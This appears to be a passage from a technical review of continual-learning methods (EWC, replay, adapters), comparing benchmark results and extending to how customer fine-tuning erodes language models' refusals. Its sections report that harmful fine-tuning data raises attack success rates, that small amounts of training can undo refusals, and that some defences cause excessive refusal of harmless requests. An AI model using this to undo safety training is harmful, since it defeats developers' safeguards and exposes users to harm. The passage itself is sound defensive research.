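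| *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* | 5 | 96.27% → 97.01% | 64.58% → 76.90% | 19.01% → 18.90% |
| van de Ven and colleagues | 20 | 84.32% → 99.06% | 60.13% → 63.03% | 19.89% → 20.64% |

The studies agree only on the class-incremental failure. In the task-incremental setting, EWC closes 96% of the gap between plain and joint training in van de Ven and colleagues' study and 21% in *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints*. In the domain-incremental setting, it closes 8% and 36%, respectively. Much of the task-incremental difference comes from the plain networks, whose scores range from 84% to 96%. The way a paper trains its baseline can therefore greatly change how useful a method appears.

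Scores for output matching vary even more. Learning without Forgetting scored 49.37% in the class-incremental test in *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints*, but 22% to 24% in the other two studies. The paper partly attributes its high score to fixing the number of output classes in advance. This can't fully explain the score, because van de Ven and colleagues also used all ten outputs from the start and got 21.9%. On Split CIFAR-10 in the same paper, output matching scored 13.9%, below the 15.6% for plain training. It did much better in the task-incremental version, scoring 93.0%, compared with 67.3% for EWC and 93.1% for joint training. It also scored far higher than the penalty methods on a longer sequence of 20 tasks from CIFAR-100.

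All these scores date from 2022 or earlier, so they serve better as reference points than as a current ranking.

### A newer comparison with isolation methods

Aldaajani and colleagues' work on SPARS, published in October 2026, includes a broader table of results for networks trained from scratch on ten tasks from TinyImageNet. In the task-incremental setting, penalties scored 19–45%, isolation methods 21–52%, stored-example replay 25–52%, and generated replay 38–61%. Joint training reached 82.1%. The ranges overlap so much that a method's family is a poor guide to its score.

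In the class-incremental setting, the table has no scores for the pure isolation methods. It lists Memory Aware Synapses, a penalty method, at 27.8%, above every method that replays stored examples.

At least one of the scores copied from other papers seems to be mislabelled. The table describes every score as an average over all stages of training, and gives online EWC (the version with a single merged penalty) 19.49% on class-incremental CIFAR-10. But the network has only two classes to distinguish after the first stage, and a score of 95% there would contribute 19 points to a five-stage average, leaving almost nothing for the other four stages. Even a network that classified only the latest pair of classes correctly would average about 46%. The 19.49% is almost certainly accuracy after the last stage, so comparing it with SPARS's 59.3%, which is an average over stages, exaggerates the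 difference.

If the operator has a reliable task label, separate networks or another strict isolation scheme are the natural first choice. Penalties and output matching can do as well when storage is limited, but they need testing on the old task. Without a label, penalties are worth trying when the outputs stay the same and only the inputs change. When new classes arrive, the evidence is much stronger for replay or separate class models.

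### Does forgetting become inevitable without task information?

Cheng (2026), in *Context Channel Capacity*, argues that a network must forget unless it receives information about which task it faces. The argument concerns the context signal, meaning any input that helps to identify the task, such as a label. Context channel capacity, $C$, is the largest amount of information, in bits, that this signal can pass to the weights used for prediction. Identifying one of $K$ equally likely tasks takes $\log_2 K$ bits, or 2.32 bits for five tasks. Cheng's main theorem states that

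$$\text{average forgetting} \;\ge\; \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{C}{\log_2 K}\right) \times \text{maximum forgetting}$$

where maximum forgetting is that of a network that retains only its latest task. EWC uses the same weights for every input, so its capacity is zero and the theorem predicts maximum forgetting for any λ.

Cheng's test on class-incremental split MNIST fits this prediction. Over four runs, EWC had 18.9% accuracy and 97.6% forgetting, compared with 18.7% and 97.1% for plain training.

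Other results in the same paper contradict the general claim. Replay and CFlow, a method that changes the weights using a learned differential equation, both have zero capacity by Cheng's measure, yet replay forgot only 12.5% and CFlow only 6.1%. Both train on old examples, so a narrower claim about learning without old data might still hold. But output matching, which stores no old examples, forgot 54.8%, well below the maximum. Its accuracy was 24.2%, however, so it also learned the tasks less well.

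Domain-incremental tests are a cleaner check, because EWC receives neither old data nor a task label. Van de Ven and Tolias trained networks on ten versions of MNIST with differently shuffled pixels. Plain training averaged 78.5%, EWC 94.3% and joint training 97.6%, so EWC closed 83% of the gap between plain and joint training. On split MNIST, EWC also raised accuracy, from 64.58% to 76.90%, and Memory Aware Synapses reached 84.41% in the same study. Some forgetting remained in every case, but it was far below the maximum. Cheng leaves domain-incremental tests to future work.

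Cheng's proof wrongly assumes that weights suited to one task perform at about chance level on any other. Joint training can produce a single set of weights that classifies all ten digits with about 98% accuracy, without a context signal. The proof also overstates the lower bound on forgetting. For five tasks and zero capacity, its inequality gives 66% of maximum forgetting. Cheng gets 100% by dropping a negative term, which raises the bound without justification.

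Cheng contrasts EWC with a hypernetwork, a network that generates another network's weights from the context signal. When given the task label, the hypernetwork had 98.8% accuracy and no forgetting. But it trained on all five tasks together, so its result should be compared with joint training and is not evidence about learning in sequence. EWC learns the tasks one at a time and, with a task label, also scores between 97% and 99% in the three studies above.

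The evidence supports the conclusion that EWC and similar penalties fail when a network has to learn new classes without old data or a task label. It does not show that every network without task information must forget.

### Twenty robot tasks

The ranking changes again on control tasks. *Continual World* (Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues, 2021) trained a simulated robot arm on ten tasks, such as closing a window and pulling out a peg, then on the same ten again. Each stage lasted a million steps, and each method was run 20 times. The network was always given the task's identity and had a separate output layer for each task.

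Besides success and forgetting, they measured forward transfer, which compares how quickly a network learns a new task with how quickly a fresh network learns it. If $A$ is the average success rate during training on the task and $A_0$ is the fresh network's average, then

$$\text{forward transfer} = \frac{A-A_0}{1-A_0}$$

For example, averages of 0.5 and 0.6 give a forward transfer of −0.25. In the table, success just after learning equals final success plus forgetting.

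| Method | Success just after learning | Forgetting | Final success | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Uniform penalty | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.43 | −0.71 |
| EWC | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.60 | −0.17 |
| PackNet | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| Replay of all past experience | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.12 | −1.34 |

PackNet, EWC and a uniform penalty forgot almost equally little, so PackNet's advantage over EWC, and EWC's over the uniform penalty, came almost entirely from learning new tasks better. Although replay stored every past experience, it learned little, which is the main reason it forgot little. Wołczyk and colleagues suspect the problem was the critic, which estimates future rewards and, under replay, has to do so for all the tasks at once.

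Joint training scored well below PackNet, reaching 0.51, or 0.65 after the researchers adjusted for differences in reward size, so it is not an upper limit here. But this version of PackNet needs to know the total number of tasks in advance, and it used 50% more parameters than plain training. It also did not learn the ten tasks faster the second time, and its forward transfer fell from 0.21 in the first half to 0.17 in the second.

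### What an average can hide

A high average over tasks does not show that every task meets its specification. If average accuracy over $T$ tasks is $A$ percent, the worst task could have an accuracy as low as

$$TA - 100(T-1)$$

percent, or zero if this is negative. EWC's 97.01% over five tasks is compatible with one task at 85% and four at 100%. If the specification requires 95% on each task, the average alone can establish this only if it is at least 99% for five tasks, or 99.75% for 20. PackNet's final success of 0.80 could mean that the robot performs every task fairly well or that it fails four of the 20 completely. An operator should therefore ask for the accuracy on each old task.

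Average accuracy also includes the newest task, which the network has had no chance to forget. A network that gets everything right on the newest task and everything wrong on the others scores 50% on a two-task test and 10% on a ten-task test. Comparing averages from sequences of different lengths can therefore mislead, even when the methods behave identically.

How researchers divide the data into tasks can determine whether a method appears to help. In *Elastic Weight Consolidation for Knowledge Graph Continual Learning*, Jhajj and Lin (2026) tested elastic weight consolidation (EWC) on a model trained to fill in missing facts in a knowledge graph, a network of items linked by relations such as "capital of". They divided the same facts into four tasks in two ways and scored the model by how high it ranked the right answers. When each task had its own types of relation, EWC reduced forgetting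 from 12.62% to 6.85%. When the facts were divided at random, EWC increased forgetting from 2.81% to 5.08%. EWC narrowed the gap between the two divisions partly by increasing forgetting on the random one, though Jhajj and Lin take the narrower gap as a sign that effective methods generalise.

Task order can matter too. Van de Ven and colleagues drew a new class order for each run and averaged the results. This is fair to the methods but hides how bad an unlucky order can be, which matters to an operator whose updates arrive in only one order. Wołczyk and colleagues tried another order of their robot tasks, and their findings didn't change.

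Easy data can also make a weak method look good. One version of Cheng's hypernetwork system identified the task from simple pixel statistics of a batch of images. It reached 98.9% accuracy on split MNIST but only 54.4% on CIFAR-10, where these statistics barely differ between tasks. When given the task, the system reached 77.7% on CIFAR-10. Cheng calls split MNIST "a dangerous benchmark" for this reason. Shortened training was also misleading, because every method that seemed to work in Cheng's quick trials failed at full scale.

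A new method can look better than an existing one just because the existing one was poorly tuned. Several papers had reported that EWC did badly on task-incremental split MNIST, but Van de Ven and Tolias got 98.64% with it by trying values of λ several orders of magnitude larger than usual. They attribute the need for such large values to how easy the tasks are, which makes the estimated parameter importances tiny. When a new method beats EWC, it is worth checking which values of λ the researchers tried and whether the best one was at the edge of their range.

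When results are averaged over only a few runs, a difference between methods can be due to chance. On task-incremental Split CIFAR-10, *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* reports an average accuracy over five runs of 67.3% for EWC and 64.7% for plain training, with standard deviations of 7.1 and 8.5 points. If the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 5 points, so the 2.6-point gain could easily be noise. Van de Ven's larger comparison of Fisher estimates used a different set-up, and there EWC gained about 14 points or more on the same division of the data. Even a precise average describes the training method, but an operator releases a single network, which may come from one of the worse runs.

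## Penalties and isolation in language models

In the benchmark tests, researchers have a training set for each old task and a right answer for each test example, but someone adapting a language model often has neither. The model's developer first trains it to predict the next token in a large collection of text, then to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A company that later fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on the company's own data, wants to preserve its general ability, its refusal of harmful requests, or both. Whatever the company wants to preserve is the old task.

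Wang, Zhang and Zheng note in *Parameter Importance-Driven Continual Learning for Foundation Models* (2025) that ordinary users have little access to a model's original training data, which limits both replay and penalties. The developer may keep private the examples used to train the model to refuse.

No single loss measures a language model's general ability. A model's prediction loss on web text can stay level while its arithmetic gets much worse, so researchers test several abilities separately. A specification for refusals needs at least a limit on harmful answers and a limit on refusals of harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would meet the first limit.

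Developers may also change what they require of a model. In *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of continual learning in language models, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) distinguish losing a behaviour that developers still want from a conflict between old and new norms. A weight penalty resists both kinds of change, so it can also hinder a correction that developers intend.

### Estimating importance without the old data

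EWC uses the same penalty in language models as elsewhere, but the operator has to find data for estimating the Fisher information. Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025), in *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2*, trained all 2 billion weights of the language model Gemma2 on Lithuanian web text. They estimated the Fisher information from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, instead of Gemma2's original training data. They tried six values of the penalty strength λ between 0 and 10¹². Without a penalty, the model lost much of its ability to solve school mathematics problems. They report that EWC reduced forgetting on all seven English benchmarks and improved performance on five of the seven Lithuanian ones. The model kept its mathematical ability when λ was above a million, but at the largest value the model hardly changed.

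One of those seven benchmarks was MMLU, so that result provides little evidence about other abilities. The retained mathematics is better evidence, although MMLU also has mathematics questions. The derivation of EWC does not imply that the weights behind multiple-choice answers also support all the model's other abilities, and Šliogeris and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of data still needs a theoretical justification.

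The natural sample for estimating each weight's importance to refusals is a set of harmful requests paired with refusals. But if the model already refuses these requests with near certainty, the gradients on them are small, so the importance estimates may be too small. Liu and Chang found this problem in image classifiers.

During training, EWC stores the current weights, the old weights and the importances, which together take three times the memory of the original model (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning*, 2026). For 7 billion weights at two bytes per number, that is 42 GB instead of 14 GB, before counting gradients. Calculating the Fisher exactly would also require a gradient for every possible next token, usually tens of thousands, so researchers tend to use the empirical Fisher, which needs a gradient only for the token that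 actually follows.

A weight penalty needs less memory and computation if it covers fewer weights. *FisherEdit* (2026), a paper on small corrections to a model's knowledge, uses 1,000 MMLU examples to estimate importances only for the matrices that the corrections will change.

### What a low-rank adapter protects

Most fine-tuning now avoids changing the original weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

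$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, $A$ has 8 rows and $B$ has 8 columns. The pair is called an adapter and contains 65,536 weights, about 0.4% as many as $W_0$.

Switching the adapter off removes $BA$ and leaves $W_0$. As with any frozen path, this restores the old model for every input, provided that training changed nothing else the old model uses, such as its normalization settings, output layer or list of tokens. If the operator has merged the adapter by adding $BA$ into $W_0$ to save computation, subtracting $BA$ recovers the old weights only up to rounding error, so restoring them exactly requires the original file.

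A layer with its adapter on maps the input $h$ to $W_0h + BAh$. The first term is the same as before, but the second can change the layer's output on any input from earlier training. The adapter's rank limits the number of directions in which the output can change but not the size of the change, so even at rank 1 the second term can be much larger than the first.

If the old and new tasks were separate, a router could send old inputs to the model without the adapter. This does not work for refusals, because a company that adapts a model to mathematics keeps the adapter on, and a harmful request may arrive at any time. The adapted model has to refuse that request, but isolation does not protect the model's behavior when the adapter is on. An operator who needs only a label, and no generated text, can more safely freeze the whole model and train a separate final layer on its embeddings, since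 that layer is simple enough to certify.

A model can still forget when it is fine-tuned with adapters. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics and then fine-tuned it on programming with adapters of rank 16. Its programming test score rose from 57.1% to 62.5%, but its mathematics test score fell from 73.0% to 42.3%. They had chosen adapters because changing all the weights also caused a substantial drop.

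Wang and colleagues trained models on sequences of eight language tasks and then tested them on programming problems. Llama3-8B, which has 8 billion weights, solved at most 2.4% of the problems after training with EWC and 27–30% after training with an ordinary adapter. The larger Qwen3-14B, which they trained for one pass over each task instead of five, did better with EWC in all three task sequences, though only slightly in one. It solved 55–61% of the problems with EWC and 41–57% with the adapter. They also trained the adapters with a step size ten times as large as the one they used for the other methods. The advantage of adapters therefore seems to depend heavily on the training settings.

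### Orthogonal adapters

O-LoRA gives each task its own adapter and tries to keep the adapters from interfering. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes the procedure: freeze the original weights and the earlier adapters, leave all of them switched on, and train only the newest. If $A_i$ is the input matrix of an earlier adapter and $A_t$ that of the new one, the aim is

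$$A_i A_t^\top = 0 \quad \text{for every } i < t$$

Making a new adapter orthogonal to the earlier ones makes it respond to different directions in the input. For example, if the first adapter responds only to the first coordinate of an input, the second may respond only to the second coordinate. But an input from the first task can have nonzero values in both. If the input is (3, 4), the second adapter responds to the 4 and changes the output, even though the two adapters are orthogonal. The new adapter is sure to leave old outputs unchanged only if old inputs have no component in the directions it responds to.

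O-LoRA's orthogonality condition also applies only between adapters. General ability and refusals normally lie in $W_0$, which has no adapter, so O-LoRA places no constraint on the first round of fine-tuning. It could protect refusals more directly if the developer had trained them through a separate adapter.

*CoDe-LoRA* (2026) notes that the orthogonality is only approximate because implementations enforce it through a penalty. The study of learning facts set the penalty's strength at 0.005, the value that reduced overlap without lowering accuracy on five trial facts. *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) finds that the penalty adds little when the tasks already use nearly orthogonal directions.

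When tasks interfere, the gain from O-LoRA can be large. Chen and colleagues compared seven methods on T5-Large, an older language model, using two benchmarks with two task orders each. Average forgetting was 9.1 points for O-LoRA, 28.4 for EWC and 40.1 for a single adapter trained on each task in turn. Average performance was 47.9 for O-LoRA, 30.8 for EWC and 26.2 for the single adapter. These tests measure how well the model remembers earlier fine-tuning tasks, which is what O-LoRA is designed to protect.

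### Why penalties are rare on their own

Chen and colleagues list 18 representative fine-tuning methods, of which only one uses a weight penalty, and it combines the penalty with replay. They give three reasons why penalties are rare: estimating importance is too computationally demanding with billions of weights, adapters already provide much of the protection, and the weights that matter may change from task to task in networks this large.

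The first reason seems overstated. Adam, the usual training algorithm, already keeps two extra numbers for every weight it trains, and Šliogeris and colleagues, working with a small model, needed only about four hours on eight processors for each value of λ. The second reason is true of the stored original model but not of the adapted model in use. The third is the most serious because the penalty may protect the wrong weights, and more computing power would not solve that.

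Chen and colleagues conclude that penalties work best inside adapters. Zheng and colleagues provide some support for this with EWC-LoRA, which trains one adapter per task under an EWC penalty and then merges it into the model. The penalty applies to $BA$, the product of the adapter's two matrices, because the product is what changes the model. Separate penalties on the two matrices can penalise changes that leave the model the same. For example, if each matrix has one weight, going from 2 × 3 to 3 × 2 leaves the product at 6, but separate penalties would apply to both changes. On an image benchmark, final accuracy was 83.0% with no penalty, 86.4% with separate penalties and 87.9% with a penalty on the product.

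On a sequence of text classification tasks, EWC-LoRA averaged 63.1% with a 1-billion-weight Llama model, compared with 60.0% for O-LoRA. With T5-Large, the scores were 76.4% and 75.0%. A well-placed penalty can therefore compete with orthogonal adapters, even though EWC performed poorly in the survey. All these scores measure performance on earlier fine-tuning tasks, not whether the model would still refuse a harmful request.

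### Refusals as the old task

*Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani et al., 2025) treats refusal as the first task and a customer's fine-tuning as the second. It assumes that the provider controls the training but not the data customers upload. The provider first trains a model on 10,000 examples, half harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that look harmful. It then fine-tunes the model on one of three tasks: school mathematics, judging whether film reviews are positive, or writing Python code. The customer supplies 5,000 examples for each of the first two tasks and 10,000 for code.

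All runs use rank-8 adapters. The main measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests to which the model gives a harmful answer, averaged over three collections of requests. Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate, then accuracy on the new task, for LLaMA2-7B when the customer's data are entirely harmless.

| Method | Mathematics | Film reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
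| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% / 24.8% | 6.2% / 95.4% | 46.4% / 20.7% |
| EWC | 44.8% / 23.8% | 1.6% / 92.2% | 8.7% / 8.5% |
| Output matching | 2.7% / 20.4% | 2.1% / 94.5% | 4.3% / 18.9% |
| Dark Experience Replay (DER) | 0.5% / 22.0% | 0.7% / 94.4% | 0.5% / 18.9% |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2% / 22.0% | 0.2% / 87.3% | 0.0% / 20.1% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% / 22.6% | 1.6% / 95.4% | 0.4% / 20.7% |
| MagMax | 16.0% / 22.8% | 2.2% / 90.4% | 9.3% / 14.6% |

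Output matching penalises changes in the last hidden layer's output on the customer's inputs. DER, Refresh Learning and A-GEM keep safety examples equal in number to 5% of the customer's data. DER trains the model to reproduce its original outputs on these examples. Refresh Learning replays them, with a brief unlearning step before each update. A-GEM removes the part of each update that would raise the loss on them. MagMax merges models after training by keeping the larger of the tasks' changes to each weight.

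The methods that stored safety examples did best. EWC seems to have been too weak on mathematics, where the model still answered 44.8% of harmful requests, and too strong on code, where accuracy fell by more than half. Choosing a different λ for each task might have helped, but a provider would have to repeat the search for every customer. The code test has 164 problems, so small differences in accuracy mean little. Scores of 20.7% and 18.9% differ by three problems.

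Alssum and colleagues then made a tenth of the customer's examples harmful. They did not test EWC under this condition. Attack success rates were now 77–87% with ordinary fine-tuning, rose to 7–17% with A-GEM, and stayed between 1.7% and 5.9% with DER. A-GEM's projection prevents the loss on stored examples from increasing only to a first approximation, as with other gradient projection methods, although the paper says it formally ensures this. With output matching, the attack success rates on all three tasks were identical to those with harmless data. That would be a striking coincidence, so one set of figures may be a copying error.

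The next table gives attack success rates on the mathematics task as the share of harmful data rises. Lisa is an earlier defence that also trains on safety examples.

| Method | No harmful examples | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% | 84.8% |
| Output matching | 2.8% | 2.7% | 55.6% | 59.9% |
| DER | 0.5% | 2.3% | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| Lisa | 0.0% | 1.8% | 3.9% | 7.1% |

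Output matching fails abruptly as the harmful share of the customer's data rises from 10% to 20%. It has no safety examples of its own and compares the old and new models only on what the customer uploads. DER needs very few stored safety examples. At a 10% harmful share, its attack success rate was 2.3% with 250 examples and 3.5% with 50. Organisations therefore have a strong reason to keep even a small sample of their safety data if they can.

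DER also led to lower attack success rates than ordinary fine-tuning on two other models. On the mathematics task, the rates were 7.1% against 83.7% on Mistral-7B and 4.0% against 78.8% on Gemma-2B.

### Choosing which examples to train on

A provider with no safety examples can instead leave out the customer examples that do the most damage. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measures the size of the gradient each example produces. A large gradient means the example's answer is very different from what the model would say, often a terse answer where the model would write a long one. In the paper's tests, training on such examples moved the model back towards its behaviour before safety training. The method discards examples with unusually high or low losses, then trains on the 20% of each batch whose gradient sizes are closest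 to the median.

Three models were trained on four harmless tasks in turn, with rank-32 adapters. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the four stages of training.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| A random fifth of the examples | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| EWC | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| O-LoRA | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
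| Selection by gradient | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

Selection did best on all three models, with little loss of accuracy on the new tasks, though it increased computation by 51%. Part of the gain came from training on less data, since training on a random fifth of the data also lowered the attack success rate. The models still forgot a good deal. For comparison, Qwen2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 had attack success rates of 2.1% and 3.2% in a related test before any fine-tuning. Results also varied widely between stages. For selection on LLaMA-3.1, the standard deviation was 17.3 points, almost as large as the average.

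*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) finds that conflicting examples in the fine-tuning data are sufficient to damage refusals but not necessary, because safety collapsed to a comparable degree without them. According to the paper, the model still detects harmful requests internally, but fine-tuning disrupts the later layers that turn this detection into a refusal. If so, filtering the data can reduce the damage without removing its cause.

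Keeping updates away from the directions that matter for safety may not be enough either. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that training can begin in harmless directions and then curve into harmful ones. Its theory predicts that the loss of safety grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the training would multiply the loss by 16. A short trial run could therefore look safe even if the full run would not be.

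### Preparing the model for later updates

Each of these methods works only if whoever fine-tunes the model uses it. Sabbaghi and colleagues instead change the original training so that the model can better withstand ordinary fine-tuning later. Their method, FRPO, scores answers with a reward $r$ and maximises the lowest average reward that any nearby model could have:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{Q}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}[r(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\Vert\, \pi)\big] \le \rho$$

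Here π is the model in training, $Q$ is a possible fine-tuned version, $x$ is a request and $y$ is an answer. The KL divergence measures how much the two models' answer probabilities differ, and ρ limits its average over requests. The full objective also keeps π close to the starting model.

For small ρ, the worst case is roughly the average reward minus $\sqrt{2\rho}$ times its standard deviation, so FRPO favours consistent rewards. Suppose one model always earns 0.8, while another earns 1 on 90% of its answers and 0 on the rest. The second has the higher average, 0.9, but a standard deviation of 0.3. With ρ = 0.1, its worst case is about 0.77, below the first model's 0.8, so FRPO ranks the first higher.

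In the programming experiment described earlier, the best FRPO model kept 64.5% accuracy in mathematics, compared with 42.3% for the model trained only for average reward, and learned programming equally well. FRPO also preserved refusals better across 48 combinations of data, step size, training length and adapter settings. But training only raises an estimate of the worst-case reward, so it does not guarantee that the reward stays above any threshold. A customer can also fine-tune beyond the assumed limit.

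Sabbaghi and colleagues also found that larger models, with up to 32 billion weights, lost less for the same change in behaviour. The leading models of late 2026 are more capable than any in these experiments, so the exact rates may not apply to them.

### Reading a low rate of harmful answers

An attack success rate depends on who judges the answers and which requests are tested. Alssum and colleagues used another language model as the judge, so its errors affect every rate they report. The choice of requests can reverse a comparison. Bach and colleagues write that EWC worsened safety on LLaMA-3.1, but it lowered the attack success rate from 44.2% to 40.2% on their main collection of requests. The rate rose only on a second collection, from 27.8% to 31.0%, and that difference is smaller than the variation between runs.

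A model can also achieve a low attack success rate by refusing too much. When a tenth of the training data was harmful, DER refused 9–16% of harmless requests that looked harmful, compared with about 1% for ordinary fine-tuning and 1–3% for output matching. If a specification required both a low attack success rate and few refusals of harmless requests, DER would meet the first requirement but might fail the second.

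A refusal does not show that the model lacks the harmful knowledge. Wang (2025), in *Real-Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning*, argues that training often shapes only the first three to five tokens of an answer and leaves the underlying knowledge intact. In such cases, 50 to 100 examples can restore a behaviour that seemed lost. Wang's measurements come from text classification, where EWC hardly deepened the effect of training. If refusals work the same way, a small amount of further training could undo them, and testing the current model would not reveal this.

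A low attack success rate after one customer's update is also poor evidence that the rate will be low after the next customer's. In two EWC runs that started from the same model and used harmless data, the attack success rate was 1.6% after training on film reviews and 44.8% after training on mathematics.

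## Why a penalty does not bound the loss on the old task

A weight penalty does limit one quantity whatever the new data are, and the proof takes only a few lines. EWC minimises the new task's loss plus λ times the surrogate loss, $\tfrac12\sum_i F_i\Delta_i^2$, where $\Delta_i$ is how far weight $i$ has moved from its old value. At the start of training no weight has moved, so the surrogate is zero and the whole objective equals $L_{\text{new}}(\theta_{\text{old}})$, the old model's loss on the new data. If training ends with an objective no higher than this, then

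$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\Delta_i^2 \;\le\; L_{\text{new}}(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

The usual losses are never negative, so the inequality still holds without the first term. Dividing by λ gives

$$\frac12\sum_i F_i\Delta_i^2 \;\le\; \frac{L_{\text{new}}(\theta_{\text{old}})}{\lambda}$$

This holds for any network and needs no old data. Training on small batches does not always lower the objective, but the operator can check by computing it before and after training. The same argument works for Synaptic Intelligence and Memory Aware Synapses, using each method's own importances.

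The old task's loss can rise much more than the surrogate does, so an operator who chooses an acceptable rise in advance cannot rely on λ to enforce it.

### Large moves at a small cost

Suppose λ is 100 and the old model's loss on the new data is 2.3, which is what a network gets by guessing evenly among ten classes. The surrogate can then be at most 0.023. If a weight has an estimated importance of 0.000001 and no other weight moves, it can move by

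$$\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.023}{0.000001}} \approx 214$$

Most weights in a trained network are smaller than 1, so the penalty hardly restricts this one. Training will rarely move a weight that far, because doing so seldom lowers the loss on the new task, but the penalty would not prevent it.

The move is harmless if the importance is correct. If the old loss has a curvature of 0.001 in this weight, a thousand times the estimate, the same move raises the quadratic approximation of the old loss by 23. Importances can be far too low for reasons given earlier, such as very confident predictions or, in Synaptic Intelligence, a weight that began training at a good value. A weight with an importance of zero can move any distance without penalty, whatever the value of λ.

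### Moves that interact

As Huszár notes, EWC treats the off-diagonal entries of the curvature matrix as zero, so even exact importances ignore how changes in two weights combine. Suppose the old loss is exactly quadratic in two weights, with curvature

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Moving both weights up by 1 raises the old loss by $\tfrac12(1 + 1 + 2 \times 0.9) = 1.9$. Moving one up by 1 and the other down by 1 raises it by $\tfrac12(1 + 1 - 2 \times 0.9) = 0.1$. Using only the diagonal terms gives 1.0 for both moves.

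The error affects learning as well as forgetting. The table compares EWC at λ = 1 with training on both tasks together, for two new tasks. Each new task's loss is half the squared distance from its minimum, which is at (1, 1) for one task and (1, −1) for the other.

| New task's best weights | Method | Final weights | Old loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | EWC | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.475 | 0.250 |
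| (1, 1) | Joint training | (0.34, 0.34) | 0.226 | 0.429 |
| (1, −1) | EWC | (0.50, −0.50) | 0.025 | 0.250 |
| (1, −1) | Joint training | (0.91, −0.91) | 0.083 | 0.008 |

EWC stops halfway in both cases, so it forgets too much of the old task when the weights move together and learns too little of the new one when they move apart. Multiplying the importances by 1.9 would make the surrogate an upper bound on the old loss in every direction, but it would also assign a penalty of 1.9 to a move that raises the old loss by only 0.1.

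The correction grows with the number of weights, $N$. If the old loss is quadratic with its minimum at the old weights, and the importances are the exact diagonal of its curvature matrix, the true rise in the old loss is at most $N$ times the surrogate. A surrogate of 0.023 with a million weights therefore guarantees only that the old loss has risen by no more than 23,000.

No smaller factor works for every network. Take a network with a million weights whose output is 0.001 times their sum, where the right output is 0 and the loss is half the squared output. Each weight has an importance of 0.000001. If every weight increases from 0 to 0.2, the surrogate is only 0.02, but the output is 200 and the loss is 20,000. In a real network, the weight changes do not all shift the output in the same direction, so the true factor is normally far smaller, but the stored importances do not show how much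 smaller.

A cleverer use of the same stored numbers cannot solve the problem either. If the 0.9 in the matrix above were −0.9, the diagonal would be the same, but moving both weights up would raise the old task's loss by 0.1 and moving them apart would raise it by 1.9. An operator who has kept only the old weights and the diagonal cannot tell which case applies, and the right update for one is wrong for the other. *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning* (2022) studies such limits in general. It models a learner that carries a fixed number of bits from one task to the next, and proves lower bounds on how many it needs.

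### Moves beyond the quadratic region

The old loss of a neural network is not quadratic, so the full change is

$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta) - L_{\text{old}}(\theta_{\text{old}}) = g^\top\Delta + \tfrac12\Delta^\top H\Delta + R$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the old loss at the old weights and $R$ collects the higher-order terms. EWC assumes that $g$ and $R$ are both zero. A classifier with a single weight $w$ shows how much this can matter. Let it give the correct class a probability of $1/(1+e^{-w})$, and suppose training on the old task stops at 99%, where $w$ is about 4.6. The importance is $0.99 \times 0.01 = 0.0099$, so the earlier limit of 0.023 on the surrogate lets $w$ fall by 2.16.

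The old loss then rises by 0.074, more than three times the surrogate, and the probability of the correct class falls to 92%. The gradient, which was small but not zero when training stopped, contributes 0.022 of the rise, and the higher-order terms contribute 0.029. The gap between the surrogate and the true rise widens as $w$ moves further. If $w$ fell by 10, the surrogate would be 0.5 and the true rise 5.4.

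Lanzillotta and colleagues measured the error of the quadratic approximation in trained networks, using both the gradient and the curvature. When they trained with a step size of 0.00001, the weights ended an average distance of 1.23 from an old task's solution. The old loss rose by 0.30 on average, and the approximation was off by 0.15. With a step size of 0.01, the distance was 8.19, the rise 2.26 and the error 1.55. The standard deviations were about as large as the average errors. Still, an error of at least half the rise is too large for the approximation to guarantee a bound on the old loss, and EWC adds to the error by ignoring the gradient and the interactions between weights.

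### From the old training loss to the specification

A specification usually covers future inputs, but EWC computes importances from a sample of past ones. Suppose one in a thousand old-task inputs is a night image, and some weights affect only the model's outputs on those images. A random sample of 500 inputs has a 61% chance of containing no night images. If it contains none, those weights get an importance of zero, and an update can ruin the model's outputs on every night image without raising the penalty.

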